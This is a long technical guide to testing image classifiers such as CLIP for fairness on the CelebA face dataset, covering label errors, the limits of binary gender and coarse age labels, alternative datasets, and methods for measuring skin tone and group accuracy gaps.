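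Consistent labels can still be wrong. Only 2.3% of the duplicate images had conflicting "No_Beard" labels, even though 39% of the images labeled as showing a beard were labeled incorrectly. The annotators must have made the same mistake on both copies.

Liu and Guo suggest giving all photos of a person the same label, for example by a majority vote among a network's most confident predictions. That makes sense for "Male", as long as the identity numbers are right, but it would introduce errors into the labels for smiling, which can vary between photos of the same person.

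### What changed when researchers corrected one label?

Wu and colleagues have published corrected labels for one attribute, the slightly open mouth. They wrote a detailed definition that covers cases such as a cigarette or a straw between the lips, and relabelled the whole test split by hand. For the remaining images, they trained several classifiers on corrected images, accepted the labels where the classifiers agreed and a manual check found few errors, and labelled many of the others by hand. They looked at 60,858 images in total, dropped 166 as unusable and marked 797 more as not showing the mouth. The share of mouths labelled as open rose from 48% to 63%.

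They then trained a ResNet-50 on each version and tested it on both:

| | Accuracy on original test labels | Accuracy on corrected test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original labels | 94.0% | 85.2% |
| Trained on corrected labels | 85.9% | 95.3% |

According to the audit, about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A network that was always right about mouths would therefore have matched only about 88% of those labels, yet the network trained on them matched 94%. It must have learned some of the annotators' mistakes, which is possible only if those mistakes follow a pattern.

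Correcting only the test labels lowers accuracy by nine points, to 85%, which is the better estimate of how often the network is right about mouths. Wu and colleagues call this correction counter-productive, which it is if the goal is a high score. They did not compare women with men, so their experiment doesn't show how corrected labels would change a gender gap.

### How can wrong labels create or hide a gap?

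Suppose a classifier is right for 90% of women and 90% of men. The labels are wrong for 2% of the women's pictures and 10% of the men's, independently of the classifier's own mistakes. On a yes-or-no question, the classifier gets a point when it and the label are both right. It also gets one when both are wrong, since they then give the same answer:

Women: 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 88.4%

Men: 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 82.0%

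If the classifier's true accuracy is *a* for both groups, label errors create a false accuracy gap of (2*a* − 1) times the difference between the groups' label error rates. Here, with 90% accuracy and an 8-point difference, the false gap is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 points. It grows as the classifier improves, and would be 7.8 points at 99% accuracy.

If the mistakes are independent, a tester who knows the label error rate *e* can calculate the true accuracy by subtracting *e* from the measured accuracy and dividing the result by 1 − 2*e*. For the men, this is (0.82 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 90%.

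The mouth experiment suggests that independence is often a bad assumption, and correlated mistakes can hide a real gap. Suppose that the women's labels are all correct and the classifier is right for 95% of them. For every 100 men, the classifier and the labels do this:

| | Men | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 85 | Correct |
| Both wrong | 10 | Correct |
| Classifier wrong, label right | 5 | Wrong |

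Measured accuracy is 95% for both groups, so the gap appears to be zero, but the classifier's true accuracy for men is only 85%. The formula for independent mistakes would move the men's figure even further from the true value, to above 100%.

Classifiers trained on CelebA's labels are the most likely to repeat the annotators' mistakes, so comparing a linear probe with zero-shot CLIP probably makes the probe look better than it is.

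Small cells are especially vulnerable to label errors, because a low error rate in a large cell can put many of the wrong people in a small one. If annotators had wrongly called just 1% of the 7,535 non-blond men in the test split blond, 75 of the 180 men labeled blond would not be blond, and a perfect classifier would score 58% in that cell. Errors in "Male" can raise the score instead. Wu and colleagues' error rate of 4.2% would mean that about 324 of the 7,715 people labeled as men in the test split are women. If a fifth of those women were blond, they would make up about 65 of the 180 "blond men", and a classifier that is good at finding blond women would look better on blond men than it is. The "Male" label varies little across images of the same person, which suggests that the true error rate is lower, and the 4.2% comes from just 21 images. The blond-men cell is small enough that anyone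 can check every image in it.

### How to relabel a sample and recompute the gap

1. Draw a random sample from each cell. For blond hair by gender, take all 180 blond men and 300 images from each of the other three cells, which makes 1,080 in total. Don't pick images because a classifier flagged them.
2. Write down a definition with its borderline cases, such as dark blond hair or dyed tips, and allow "can't tell" as an answer.
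3. Have two people label both the target and the group attribute. Show them the same crop that the classifier gets, and hide the published labels and the classifier's predictions. Let them discuss the images they disagree on.
4. Calculate the label error rate in each cell, with its uncertainty. Ten errors in a sample of 200 is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%.
5. Score the classifier against the new labels. This takes care of correlated mistakes, because it compares each prediction directly with the corrected answer.
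6. Weight each image by the number it stands for. A sample of 300 from 7,535 non-blond men means that each image stands for about 25. If an image turns out to belong in a different cell, move it there and keep its weight.
7. Recompute the gap and report it next to the original one, with the uncertainty for both.

The weights make the number of blond men the hardest to estimate accurately. If 3 of the 300 men labeled non-blond turn out to be blond, they represent about 75 blond men whom the published labels missed, and the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 220. Relabeling more of the non-blond men would narrow that range, so it should come before work on the other cells.

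## What the binary gender and age labels leave out

Relabelling can correct a photograph of a woman marked "Male", but it can't give an accurate label to a non-binary person, whose gender fits neither "man" nor "woman", because both possible answers are wrong. CelebA's "Male" column has few clear mistakes, and the annotators in Wu and colleagues' audit rarely disagreed about it. This agreement shows that people tend to read faces in the same way, but not how the people in the photographs would describe themselves.

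### What "Male" and "Young" record

CelebA's "Male" label records whether an annotator took the person in a single photograph for a man. The published column has no value for "can't tell". *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland et al., 2023), a Meta fairness benchmark of 32,000 photographs showing 50,000 people, gave annotators that option. They couldn't determine a gender presentation for 11% of the people or an age group for 21%. Many of these people were probably far from the camera or facing away, so the shares would be lower for CelebA's close-ups.

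The column also doesn't show who is transgender. A transgender man is labeled male or female depending on what annotators took him for, and nothing distinguishes him from others with the same label. His label may also differ between photographs from before and after his transition. Liu and Guo suggest giving all pictures of a person the majority label, which would then overwrite a real change in how he looked.

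"Young" is vaguer still. It has no published age cut-off, and the annotators seem to have used a higher one for men than for women. By contrast, Gustafson and colleagues told their annotators to use "younger" for people who looked under 25, "middle" for 25 to 65 and "older" for over 65. With these ranges, a reader knows roughly who is in each group, even though nobody can tell someone's exact age from a face.

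### How much can a coarse group hide?

Suppose a classifier is right for 90% of the young people in a test. Of the people labelled not young, 90% are aged 40 to 74, and the classifier is right for 90% of them too. The other 10% are 75 or older, and it is right for only 60% of them. Accuracy for everyone labelled not young is

0.90 × 90% + 0.10 × 60% = 87%

The gap between the young and not-young groups is three points, which most testers would call small, but the classifier is wrong about two in five of the oldest people.

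A subgroup lowers the group's accuracy by its shortfall times its share of the group, here 30 points × 0.10, or 3 points. A reader who sees only the 87% can't recover the subgroup's accuracy from it. Accuracy on people over 75 could be anywhere from 0%, with 96.7% on the others, to 100%, with 85.6% on the others. Whenever a subgroup's share of the group is no larger than the group's error rate, the classifier could be wrong about everyone in the subgroup and still produce the published figure.

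This can happen with a real system. Gustafson and colleagues tested Detic, a model that draws boxes around whatever a text prompt names, and scored how many people it found and how tightly its boxes fitted them. Backpackers were among the categories with the largest age differences. Detic scored 45.4 on younger backpackers, 42.1 on middle-aged ones and 29.8 on older ones. In the benchmark as a whole, the middle group is about nine times as large as the older one. If backpackers have the same mix, merging those two groups into "not young" gives a score of about 40.9, and a gap of 15.6 points shrinks to 4.5. (Older people don't always come off worst. For trumpet players they had the highest score, 38.4 against 22.8 for the younger group.)

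CelebA labels people only as young or not young, so users who want to split the "not young" group by age have to add their own labels. Estimating an accuracy of 60% to within ten points takes about 92 images. If a tenth of the people labelled not young are 75 or older, a tester would have to look through roughly 920 images from that group to find 92 in that age range.

### The case against reading gender from faces

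Some researchers object to "Male" on the more basic ground that nobody should infer gender from a face. They mainly criticize automatic gender recognition, software that guesses a person's gender from a picture.

In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) reviewed 58 papers on automatic gender recognition, published between 1995 and 2017 in leading pattern-recognition journals and conferences. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as binary and 72.4% treated it as unchangeable. In one paper, the researchers wrote of a photograph tagged "female" that "we suspect it is a man in a wig", without considering that the person might be transgender.

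Keyes argues that people know their own gender and that their knowledge takes priority over anyone else's impression. Software that infers gender from a face is based on the opposite assumption, that an outsider can determine someone's gender by looking. Adding transgender people to the training data may lower the error rate, but the software still assigns people a gender without asking them. Keyes therefore calls a trans-inclusive version "a contradiction in terms" and advises designers not to build or use the technology. Researchers who need to know people's gender should ask them or use what they have already disclosed.

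Papers in the field proposed using gender recognition software to control access to bathrooms, alerting an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender walked in. Keyes points out that for a transgender person, such an alert could end in a confrontation with the police. Keyes also argues that errors which fall mostly on one group are discrimination, however small the group, even if every system makes some errors.

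Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, measured how much gender classifiers' error rates differ between genders. They collected 2,450 Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had used to describe their own gender, and ran them through classifiers sold by Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft.

| Hashtag | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest service |
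|---|---|---|
| #woman | 98.3% | 95.1% to 100% |
| #man | 97.6% | 95.4% to 99.4% |
| #transwoman | 87.3% | 77.4% to 94.3% |
| #transman | 70.5% | 61.7% to 76.0% |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0% | 0% |

The last row contains zeros because the services could answer only "male" or "female", so Scheuerman and colleagues counted every answer about these people as wrong. The other rows measure how often the services were right, and the 27-point gap between #man and #transman is far too large to be chance in samples of 350. However, the hashtags overlap, since some transgender men also use #man, and people who tag their pictures this way may look different from those who don't.

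A test that compares only men and women would not have revealed the lower accuracy for transgender men. If they made up 1% of the men in a test set, they would lower the accuracy for men only from 97.6% to 97.3%.

Error rates don't measure how much being misgendered matters to people. For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 transgender people, three of whom worked in technology. All 13 had serious concerns about the assumptions behind automatic gender recognition, and none could think of a benefit it would bring its users. Seven thought being misgendered by a machine would be worse than being misgendered by a person, some because a computer seems more objective and others because one can correct a person. Three thought it would be equally bad. The other three would mind it less, and two of them said they would put it down to bad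 design. The study recruited people through Facebook groups, personal contacts and fliers, so it can't show how common each view is. Better accuracy wouldn't answer every objection, since several of the 13 rejected the idea that a face reveals a gender at all.

Most dataset builders say little about where their gender labels come from. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, examined the documentation of 92 image databases used in face analysis. In 33 of them, every image had a label for gender or race, and all 33 had gender labels. Only four of the 33 came with an explanation of how the gender labels were assigned, although the builders often described lighting and camera angles at length. CelebA, which has only two gender values, also has no published labeling instructions. Researchers overlook similar problems in other kinds of data. Fabris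 and colleagues list many fairness papers that compare the sexes in German Credit, a popular set of loan records, even though existing documentation shows that a person's sex can't be reliably recovered from those records.

These studies are strong evidence that commercial gender classifiers were wrong about transgender people much more often than about others, and that researchers adopted two categories with little thought. Keyes also concludes that no such software is acceptable, but that depends on a view about what gender is. Someone who thinks gender is partly how others see a person could accept all these measurements and still reject Keyes's conclusion.

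### Does the objection apply to a fairness test?

In the usual CelebA test, the classifier predicts hair colour, and the tester then uses the "Male" label to sort the results. No software guesses anyone's gender, so there is no risk of such a guess setting off an alert at a bathroom door. But annotators still assigned people a gender without asking them, and the label's two values leave some people out.

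When a tester asks CLIP to choose between "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", gender is the target attribute, and Keyes's objection applies in full. A tester who only wants to know whether CLIP works equally well for different people can nearly always choose another target.

One defence of perceived labels is that discrimination often follows perception. A landlord who refuses to rent to women turns away people he takes for women, however they identify. This argument applies even more strongly to an image classifier, which has only the picture to go on. If CLIP misses blond hair on people who look like men, perceived gender describes the failure slightly better than self-reported gender would.

 

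This defence supports labelling appearance, but it doesn't show that CelebA's labels are good. Perceived appearance depends partly on the observer, and CelebA's annotators, probably young adults in mainland China, may read a face differently from an employer in Brazil. Appearance also doesn't divide into exactly two categories. And a test on perceived gender can't show how a system treats people who share an identity but look different from one another, such as the transgender men in the hashtag study.

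Another defence is that even a coarse label can expose a large failure. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) cites the best-known case, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which compared three commercial gender classifiers on women and men with lighter and darker skin. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and stayed under 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The gender labels were as crude as CelebA's, since according to Scheuerman and colleagues, the annotators chose "male" or "female" from each politician's name, title and photograph. Still, no plausible correction to those labels would remove a gap of nearly 34 points.

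This defence justifies using "Male" and "Young" to find a serious problem, but not to declare a system fair. A large gap between two coarse groups means that the system is failing many people in one of them, provided that label errors are too rare to explain the gap. A small gap is no evidence that the system works for everyone inside the groups, as the example of people over 75 shows.

Scheuerman and colleagues, though critical of gender labels, say that software meant to reduce gender bias may need them, such as a system for hiring more women. That system should count transgender women as women. But transgender people also face discrimination in hiring, and checking for it would require a separate label, which could reveal someone's gender history without their consent or help an employer reject them.

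### Datasets with other labels

Several datasets offer an alternative to CelebA's two columns. They differ most in who supplied the labels.

| Dataset | Size | Gender | Age | Who supplied the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 202,599 images | Male or not | Young or not | Annotators |
| UTKFace | 20,000 images | Male or female | Age in years | An algorithm, with a human check |
| FairFace | 108,000 images | Male or female | Nine bands, the last for 70 and over | Crowd workers |
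| FACET | 32,000 images, 50,000 people | More stereotypically male, more stereotypically female, or outside the binary | Under 25, 25 to 65, over 65 | Trained annotators |
| Casual Conversations, version 1 | 45,000 videos, 3,000 people | Self-reported | Self-reported | The people filmed |
| Casual Conversations, version 2 | 26,000 videos, 5,600 people | Self-reported | Self-reported | The people filmed |
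| FHIBE | 10,318 images, 1,981 people | Self-reported pronouns | Self-reported | The people photographed |

UTKFace and FairFace improve mainly on CelebA's "Young" label, and not much on its "Male" label. Either dataset would let a tester separate people in their forties from people in their seventies, though the ages are still estimated from faces.

FACET's categories describe how a person presents rather than who the person is. Applying them took a lot of work. Gustafson and colleagues trained annotators in several parts of the world, 165 of whom passed, and discarded about 80% of the candidate photographs in the first round. The third gender category contains only 95 people, an average of fewer than two for each of the benchmark's 52 occupations and activities. A model that outlines people in pictures scored 63.0 on this group, against 72.2 for people with a more male presentation and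 70.8 for those with a more female one, but with so few people the difference is very uncertain. Gustafson and colleagues acknowledge that using more categories represents more people but makes the statistics less reliable.

Zero-shot CLIP with a ViT-B/32 backbone also recognised different shares of the people in some categories depending on their gender presentation. Its recognition rate was 21.7 percentage points higher for dancers with a more female presentation than for dancers with a more male one, and 12.9 points higher for nurses. Among gardeners and craftsmen, the rate was higher for people with a more male presentation, by 16.4 and 13.6 points. These are among the larger differences in a set of 52 categories, so chance has probably exaggerated some of them. Still, several match familiar stereotypes about work. A tester could not have found these gaps with CelebA, which has no occupation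 labels.

Gustafson and colleagues criticise CelebA for its "subjective and potentially harmful attributes", naming "attractive", "big lips" and "chubby". The criticism of "attractive" is hard to dispute because two annotators often disagree about it. It applies less to hair colour, which FACET's annotators also labelled. A tester could therefore repeat a CelebA hair-colour test on FACET, where the groups are better documented. FACET's licence forbids training on its labels, so zero-shot CLIP could be tested directly, but a linear probe would have to be trained on other images.

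Meta's Casual Conversations and FHIBE, which Sony AI released in 2025, come closest to what Keyes recommends, because participants reported their own age and their own gender or pronouns. Sony also obtained consent from FHIBE's participants and paid them. Recruiting and paying each person limits a dataset's size, and FHIBE has about a twentieth as many images as CelebA. The smaller size makes small groups hard to study, although a thousand carefully recruited people can be more useful than a much larger collection with almost nobody over 75.

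Letting people report their own gender doesn't guarantee better categories. Birhane and colleagues tested CLIP-type models on photographs of 597 people from the Chicago Face Database who had classified themselves. With prompts that included "criminal" and "human being", the models were generally more likely to choose "criminal" for men than for women. The form offered participants only "Female" or "Male", so a non-binary participant would have had to pick a wrong answer.

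### How to describe the groups

A report on CelebA can define "men" once as "people labelled Male in CelebA" and use the shorter word from then on. It should also state that annotators assigned the labels from photographs. Some common phrases need more care:

| Instead of | Write |
|---|---|
| "Accuracy for older people was 87%" | "Accuracy was 87% for people labelled not Young in CelebA, which has no published age cut-off" |
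| "The classifier works equally well for all genders" | "Accuracy differed by one point between images labelled Male and not Male" |
| "The dataset contains no non-binary people" | "CelebA has no label that identifies non-binary people" |
| "We found no bias against transgender people" | "CelebA's labels do not allow a test for transgender people" |

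## Measuring skin tone when the only label is "pale skin"

CelebA's only skin-colour label is "Pale_Skin", which is nearly useless for testing whether a classifier works as well for people with dark skin as for people with light skin. The label is "yes" if an annotator thought the person looked pale and "no" for everyone else, from a slightly tanned white actor to someone with very dark brown skin.

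Only about 4.3% of CelebA's images are labeled pale, based on the ratio of one pale image to 22 others in *Imbalanced Deep Learning by Minority Class Incremental Rectification* (2018). Only the labels for gray hair, mustaches and baldness are rarer. Women make up 76% of the pale images, according to *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019), but only 58% of CelebA's training split, so a difference in results between pale people and the rest could partly be due to gender. The label is also unreliable, and Wu and colleagues' annotators disagreed about it more than five times as often as it appears in CelebA.

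*Improving Fairness in Image Classification via Sketching* (2022) uses the label to compare how smiling and attractiveness are classified for pale people and "others". It takes equal numbers from each group, which solves the problem of having few pale people, but the "others" still range from light to very dark.

### Why skin tone is not race

Gustafson and colleagues warn against using skin tone as a substitute for race when a dataset has no race column. In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) measured skin colour in the Chicago Face Database, whose participants reported their own ethnicity. Lightness distinguished Black participants from White ones, but White and Latino participants had about the same skin tone, and Indian participants, like Black participants, were darker than most of the others. A dataset with only Black and White people could therefore cover the whole range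 from light to dark without including any Asian people.

Skin tone and race are still correlated. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) found that its classifiers labelled most AI-generated faces with a lightness below 40 out of 100 as Black. Skin tone is also worth testing for its own sake. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) cites research linking skin tone to wages, education and health among minority groups in the United States.

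### Rating people by eye

One way to get better labels is to look at each person and rate their skin. Sattigeri and colleagues did this for one picture of each of CelebA's 10,177 celebrities, using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and copied the rating to that person's other pictures. They then compared types I to III (ivory to light brown) with types IV to VI (medium to very dark brown). A classifier trained to predict "Attractive" made these errors:

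| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Missed people labelled attractive | 19.2% | 31.0% |
| Wrongly called people attractive | 20.4% | 11.9% |

The classifier was slightly more accurate overall for people with darker skin, but it missed far more of the darker-skinned people whom annotators had labeled attractive. Comparing accuracy alone would have revealed almost no problem.

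Copying one rating to all of a person's pictures saves a lot of work and keeps people from changing group whenever the lighting changes. But one badly lit photograph can put all 20 or so of someone's pictures in the wrong group.

*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes the Fitzpatrick scale as a common standard in AI fairness research, but the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick designed it in 1975 to predict how patients' skin would react to ultraviolet light. Type I skin "always burns and never tans", while type VI skin never burns. The original four types were for white patients, and Fitzpatrick added the two darkest later. Doctors assign a type partly from a patient's history of sunburn, which a photograph can't show, so people who rate images choose a type by skin colour instead. Critics also say the scale distinguishes too few shades of dark skin.

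The main alternative is the Monk Skin Tone scale, which the Harvard researcher Ellis Monk designed to cover a wider range of people. Annotators choose the best match for each person from ten colour swatches. Schumann and colleagues, who include Monk, argue that ten tones is a reasonable compromise. An older chart has 36 shades, probably more than annotators can reliably tell apart.

### How much do annotators disagree?

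Annotators often disagree on the exact skin tone, but their choices are usually close. For *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026), one annotator rated 3,564 people on the 10-tone Monk scale, and two others rated 1,000 of them, 100 for each tone. On average, two annotators chose the same tone 38.8% of the time and were within one tone of each other 88% of the time. Random guessing would give 10% and 28%.

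Skin-tone ratings also vary with where annotators live. Schumann and colleagues asked five photographers in India and five in the United States to rate pictures of the same people. For one person, the photographers in India mostly chose tones 3 to 5 and those in the United States tones 5 to 7. A larger experiment with trained annotators in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines also found regional differences. Pooling the regions still gave a median rating within one tone of Monk's own for 18 of the 19 people photographed.

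A disagreement of one tone matters only near the cut-off between groups. If the darker group starts at tone 6, rating someone 5 instead of 6 changes their group, while rating them 2 instead of 3 does not. Annotators from a single country could therefore shift many people near the cut-off in the same direction.

### Calculating skin tone from pixels

Software can also calculate skin tone directly from a picture. It first finds the skin and converts its colours to CIELAB, a system with three numbers for each colour. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The other two are a*, which runs from green to red, and b*, which runs from blue to yellow. The usual measure of skin tone is the individual typology angle (ITA), in degrees:

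ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180 / π

A larger angle means lighter skin, and angles above 28 degrees correspond roughly to Fitzpatrick types I to III. In *TARA*, Paul, Hadzic and colleagues (2020) used 28 degrees as the cut-off between light and dark skin in CelebA and noted that it kept nearly everyone labelled "Pale_Skin" out of the dark group. This is a useful check on the light end of the scale, but it doesn't show that the people in the dark group have dark skin.

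Lighting is the biggest weakness. Take a face with b* = 18, photographed twice:

L* = 58: ITA = arctan(8 / 18) × 180 / π ≈ 24 degrees

L* = 62: ITA = arctan(12 / 18) × 180 / π ≈ 34 degrees

The person moves from the dark group in the first picture to the light group in the second only because the light was brighter. The change of four points is realistic, since L* moved by up to six points when Thong and colleagues measured faces that software had relit. With b* = 18, the cut-off falls at L* = 59.6, so a six-point shift could put anyone with an L* between about 54 and 66 in either group. Paul and colleagues point out that many celebrities are photographed under bright, direct light, which makes their skin look lighter than it is.

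Yellower skin also scores as darker on ITA. If two faces both have L* = 60, but one has b* = 12 and the other has b* = 24, their angles are 40 and 23 degrees, and only the first counts as light. Redness has no effect because a* isn't in the formula.

Matias and colleagues compared several automatic methods with their human ratings, including the method by Kinyanjui and colleagues, whose ITA categories Paul and colleagues had used to choose their cut-off. That method picked the right category 12% of the time, while random guessing among its eight categories would score 13%. This makes ITA a poor substitute for human judgment, but it doesn't rule out using ITA for a two-group split, because telling light skin from dark is easier than picking one of eight categories.

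### Adding hue to lightness

Thong and colleagues replaced ITA with two separate measures, lightness (L*) and hue. Hue is the angle arctan(b* / a*), and for skin it runs from 0 degrees for red to 90 for yellow. They counted skin as light above L* = 60 and as yellow above a hue of 55 degrees. On CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 CelebA pictures with the skin areas marked, they found:

| | Light | Dark | Total |
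|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 47.0% | 19.3% | 66.2% |
| Yellow | 27.5% | 6.3% | 33.8% |
| Total | 74.4% | 25.6% | 100% |

Thong and colleagues measured skin colour as it appears in the picture, so a light-skinned actor in a dim room can count as dark. Their results therefore don't show that a quarter of CelebA's pictures are of people with dark skin. Matias and colleagues trained a network to estimate Monk tones and found few faces with tones 6 to 10 in CelebA or any other dataset they checked. Their network is imperfect, and some of its training pictures came from CelebA, but its estimate was within one tone of the human rating for 87% of test images.

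Hue is a useful second measure because it hardly changed when Thong and colleagues altered the lighting, though L* still changes with lighting. In *TrustSkin*, Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025) also recommend lightness and hue over ITA, after comparing them on photographs of facial expressions. Their dark group had only 52 of 2,864 test images, spread over eight emotions, so their accuracy figures for that group are very uncertain.

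### Does skin colour affect face recognition?

Thong and colleagues tested three face recognition systems on 1,000 pairs of pictures, which came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older dataset, and not from CelebA. Half of the pairs showed the same person. All three systems were slightly more accurate for light skin and for red skin:

| System | Light | Dark | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
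| ArcFace | 95.52% | 94.39% | 95.36% | 95.07% |
| FaceNet | 94.55% | 94.04% | 94.89% | 93.81% |
| Dlib | 94.41% | 93.68% | 94.71% | 93.58% |

The gaps between light and dark skin are too small to mean much. Judging from the percentages, the dark group had only 285 pairs, so ArcFace's gap amounts to about three pairs and the other two systems' gaps to one or two. The results for smaller groups show no clear pattern. ArcFace did best on skin that was both dark and yellow (96.77%) and worst on skin that was dark and red (92.55%).

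### What happens when only the skin colour changes?

A more informative experiment changed the skin colour and tried to keep everything else the same. Thong and colleagues used an image generator to reconstruct each of the 30,000 CelebA pictures, then made versions with lighter, darker, redder and yellower skin. They ran all of them through gender classifiers from Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai and one trained on the FairFace dataset. These are the results for men:

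| Classifier | Reconstructed picture | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 94.8% | 90.7% | 97.7% |
| Microsoft | 95.8% | 92.6% | 97.7% |
| Clarifai | 85.9% | 80.1% | 92.2% |
| FairFace | 92.9% | 87.6% | 96.6% |

Lighter skin made all four classifiers more likely to mistake a man for a woman. Accuracy for women was higher with lighter skin, by at most 2.3 points.

Hue had more effect on smile detection, which a test comparing only light and dark skin would have missed. Microsoft's classifier correctly classified 80.8% of the people who weren't smiling, but only 69.8% when their skin was redder. Amazon's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 86.4%.

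The same faces appear in every version, so differences in who smiles or who is photographed can't explain these results, but the image generator might. Thong and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes changed the background or the direction of someone's gaze. If light skin goes with makeup or feminine features in the generator's training pictures, making a man's skin lighter could also have made his face look more feminine. Lightness probably affects these classifiers, but the size of the effect is less certain.

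Thong and colleagues also edited images along the generator's direction for CelebA's "Pale_Skin" label. This changed hue as well as lightness, so even a controlled experiment with the label would mix the two.

### Where should the cut-off go?

Dividing skin tones at the wrong cut-off can hide a fairness gap. In *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025) estimated skin colour in 84,602 CelebA pictures of women, using a proprietary algorithm designed to approximate readings from a measuring device. They trained a ResNet-18 to predict the label "Attractive". The darker a woman's skin, the less often the network predicted that she was attractive.

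When they split the women at L* = 60, as Thong and colleagues had done, both groups received positive predictions at close to the average rate. Shilova and colleagues warn that someone could wrongly conclude from this that the network did not discriminate. They therefore wrote an algorithm, FairGroups, that searches for the cut-offs with the largest value of

Sum over groups of: (group's share of the images) × (group's positive rate − overall positive rate)²

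Weighting by size keeps the search from picking out a handful of unusual images. The resulting groups differed more than the standard ones:

| Measure and number of groups | Standard cut-offs | FairGroups |
|---|---|---|
| Lightness, two groups | 0.045 | 0.079 |
| Lightness and hue, four groups | 0.054 | 0.084 |
| ITA, six groups | 0.078 | 0.092 |

These figures are almost certainly standard deviations, the square roots of the sum above, although the paper calls them variances. With two groups, a variance of 0.045 would require a gap of at least 42 percentage points, which is impossible if both groups are close to the average. If the figures are standard deviations, the gap is at least 9 points with the standard cut-off and at least 16 with the better cut-off.

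Searching for the largest gap tends to exaggerate it, but in this case the cut-offs also worked on new pictures. Shilova and colleagues applied the two-group lightness cut-off from CelebA to 26,906 photographs from another dataset, FFHQ, and found a gap of 0.097, compared with 0.071 for the standard cut-off. The six Fitzpatrick groups also did fairly well on CelebA without a search, which suggests that using more than two groups solves much of the problem.

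The network also exaggerated the annotators' preferences, predicting "attractive" for women with L* below 43 even less often than the annotators had chosen it. Adjusting the network's scores separately for each FairGroups group reduced a measure of the dependence between predictions and ITA from 0.126 to 0.039, where zero means no dependence, and lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 78.1%. The same adjustment with Fitzpatrick groups left the dependence at 0.095, with nearly the same loss of accuracy.

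### CLIP studies that report skin tone

Three searches of the preprint literature found no CLIP study that reports results for skin-tone groups on CelebA. One may exist, but this is not a standard test. Most research on skin tone in CelebA uses other networks. For example, *Is Fairness Only Metric Deep?* (Dullerud, Roth and colleagues, 2022) includes skin tone on CelebA in a benchmark for networks that learn to place similar images close together.

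Several studies come close to measuring how CLIP's accuracy on CelebA varies with skin tone, but none does, so anyone who needs that result will have to measure it. *From Global to Local* (2025) compares skin tones across 29 CLIP models, but on two sets of everyday photographs with about 4,600 and 3,800 pictures of people. *debiaSAE* (2024) uses CelebA to test vision-language models on blond hair and heavy makeup, but takes its race labels from a different dataset. Radford and colleagues checked the original CLIP by race, gender and age on FairFace.

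### A recommended procedure

1. Leave "Pale_Skin" out of the comparison. Use it only to check that a new measure puts most pale people at the light end.
2. Decide whether the question is about people or pictures. To learn whether CLIP works for people with dark skin, have annotators rate the people. To learn whether it reacts to the colour of the skin in the image, measure the pixels.
3. Rate everyone in the test split on the Monk scale. At about 20 pictures each, there are roughly 1,000 people. Show annotators several pictures of each person in different lighting, and check that they all show the same person.
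4. Use annotators from at least five regions. Schumann and colleagues suggest that one per region is enough when the rating draws on several pictures of a person, which makes about 5,000 ratings. For single pictures in poor light, they recommend two per region.
5. Take the median rating for each person and use at least three groups if the numbers allow. Choose the cut-offs before looking at the test results, or search for them on the validation split.
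6. Count people as well as images. Two hundred pictures of ten actors tell you much less about a group than 200 pictures of different people.
7. Pick a target that is common in every group. Smiling is a better choice than blond hair, which may be too rare among people with dark skin. Compare skin tones separately for women and men.
8. Calculate L* and hue from the skin pixels as a second measure. Move the lightness cut-off up and down by six points, and report how much the gap changes.
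9. If there are too few people with dark skin, say so and use another dataset, such as FACET, Casual Conversations or FHIBE. Matias and colleagues had to draw heavily on a collection of African faces to fill the darkest Monk tones, so relabelling CelebA alone is unlikely to be enough.

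## Getting predictions from CLIP and calculating the group gaps

Once a tester has picked a target and groups and checked the labels, the rest of a CLIP test is mostly bookkeeping. For zero-shot classification of blond hair, with women and men as the groups, the steps are:

1. Write the text prompts, choose among them using the validation images, and don't change them afterwards.
2. Run each test image through CLIP's image encoder and save the resulting vector.
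3. For each image, predict the answer whose prompt vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector.
4. Count the right and wrong predictions in each of the four cells.
5. Calculate overall accuracy and the fairness measures from those counts.
6. Work out how far chance could have moved each figure.

Only the second step, encoding the images, needs much computing, and a tester does it once because the image vectors don't depend on the prompts. With a ViT-L/14 backbone, each vector has 768 entries, so the vectors for the whole test split take up about 60 megabytes. Trying a new prompt on the saved vectors takes seconds.

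CLIP's standard code resizes an image until its shorter side fits the network, then keeps the middle square. CelebA's aligned images are 178 pixels wide and 218 high, so this crop removes about 9% of the height from the top and another 9% from the bottom, which can cut off some of the hair. Squeezing the whole image into a square keeps the hair but distorts the face. Either choice is defensible, as long as the tester reports which one they used.

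### The prompt for everyone who isn't blond

Zero-shot classification needs a prompt for each answer, and the second one is easy to neglect. CLIP predicts "blond" if

similarity(image, blond prompt) − similarity(image, other prompt) > 0

Changing the other prompt therefore changes the classifier just as much as changing the blond one.

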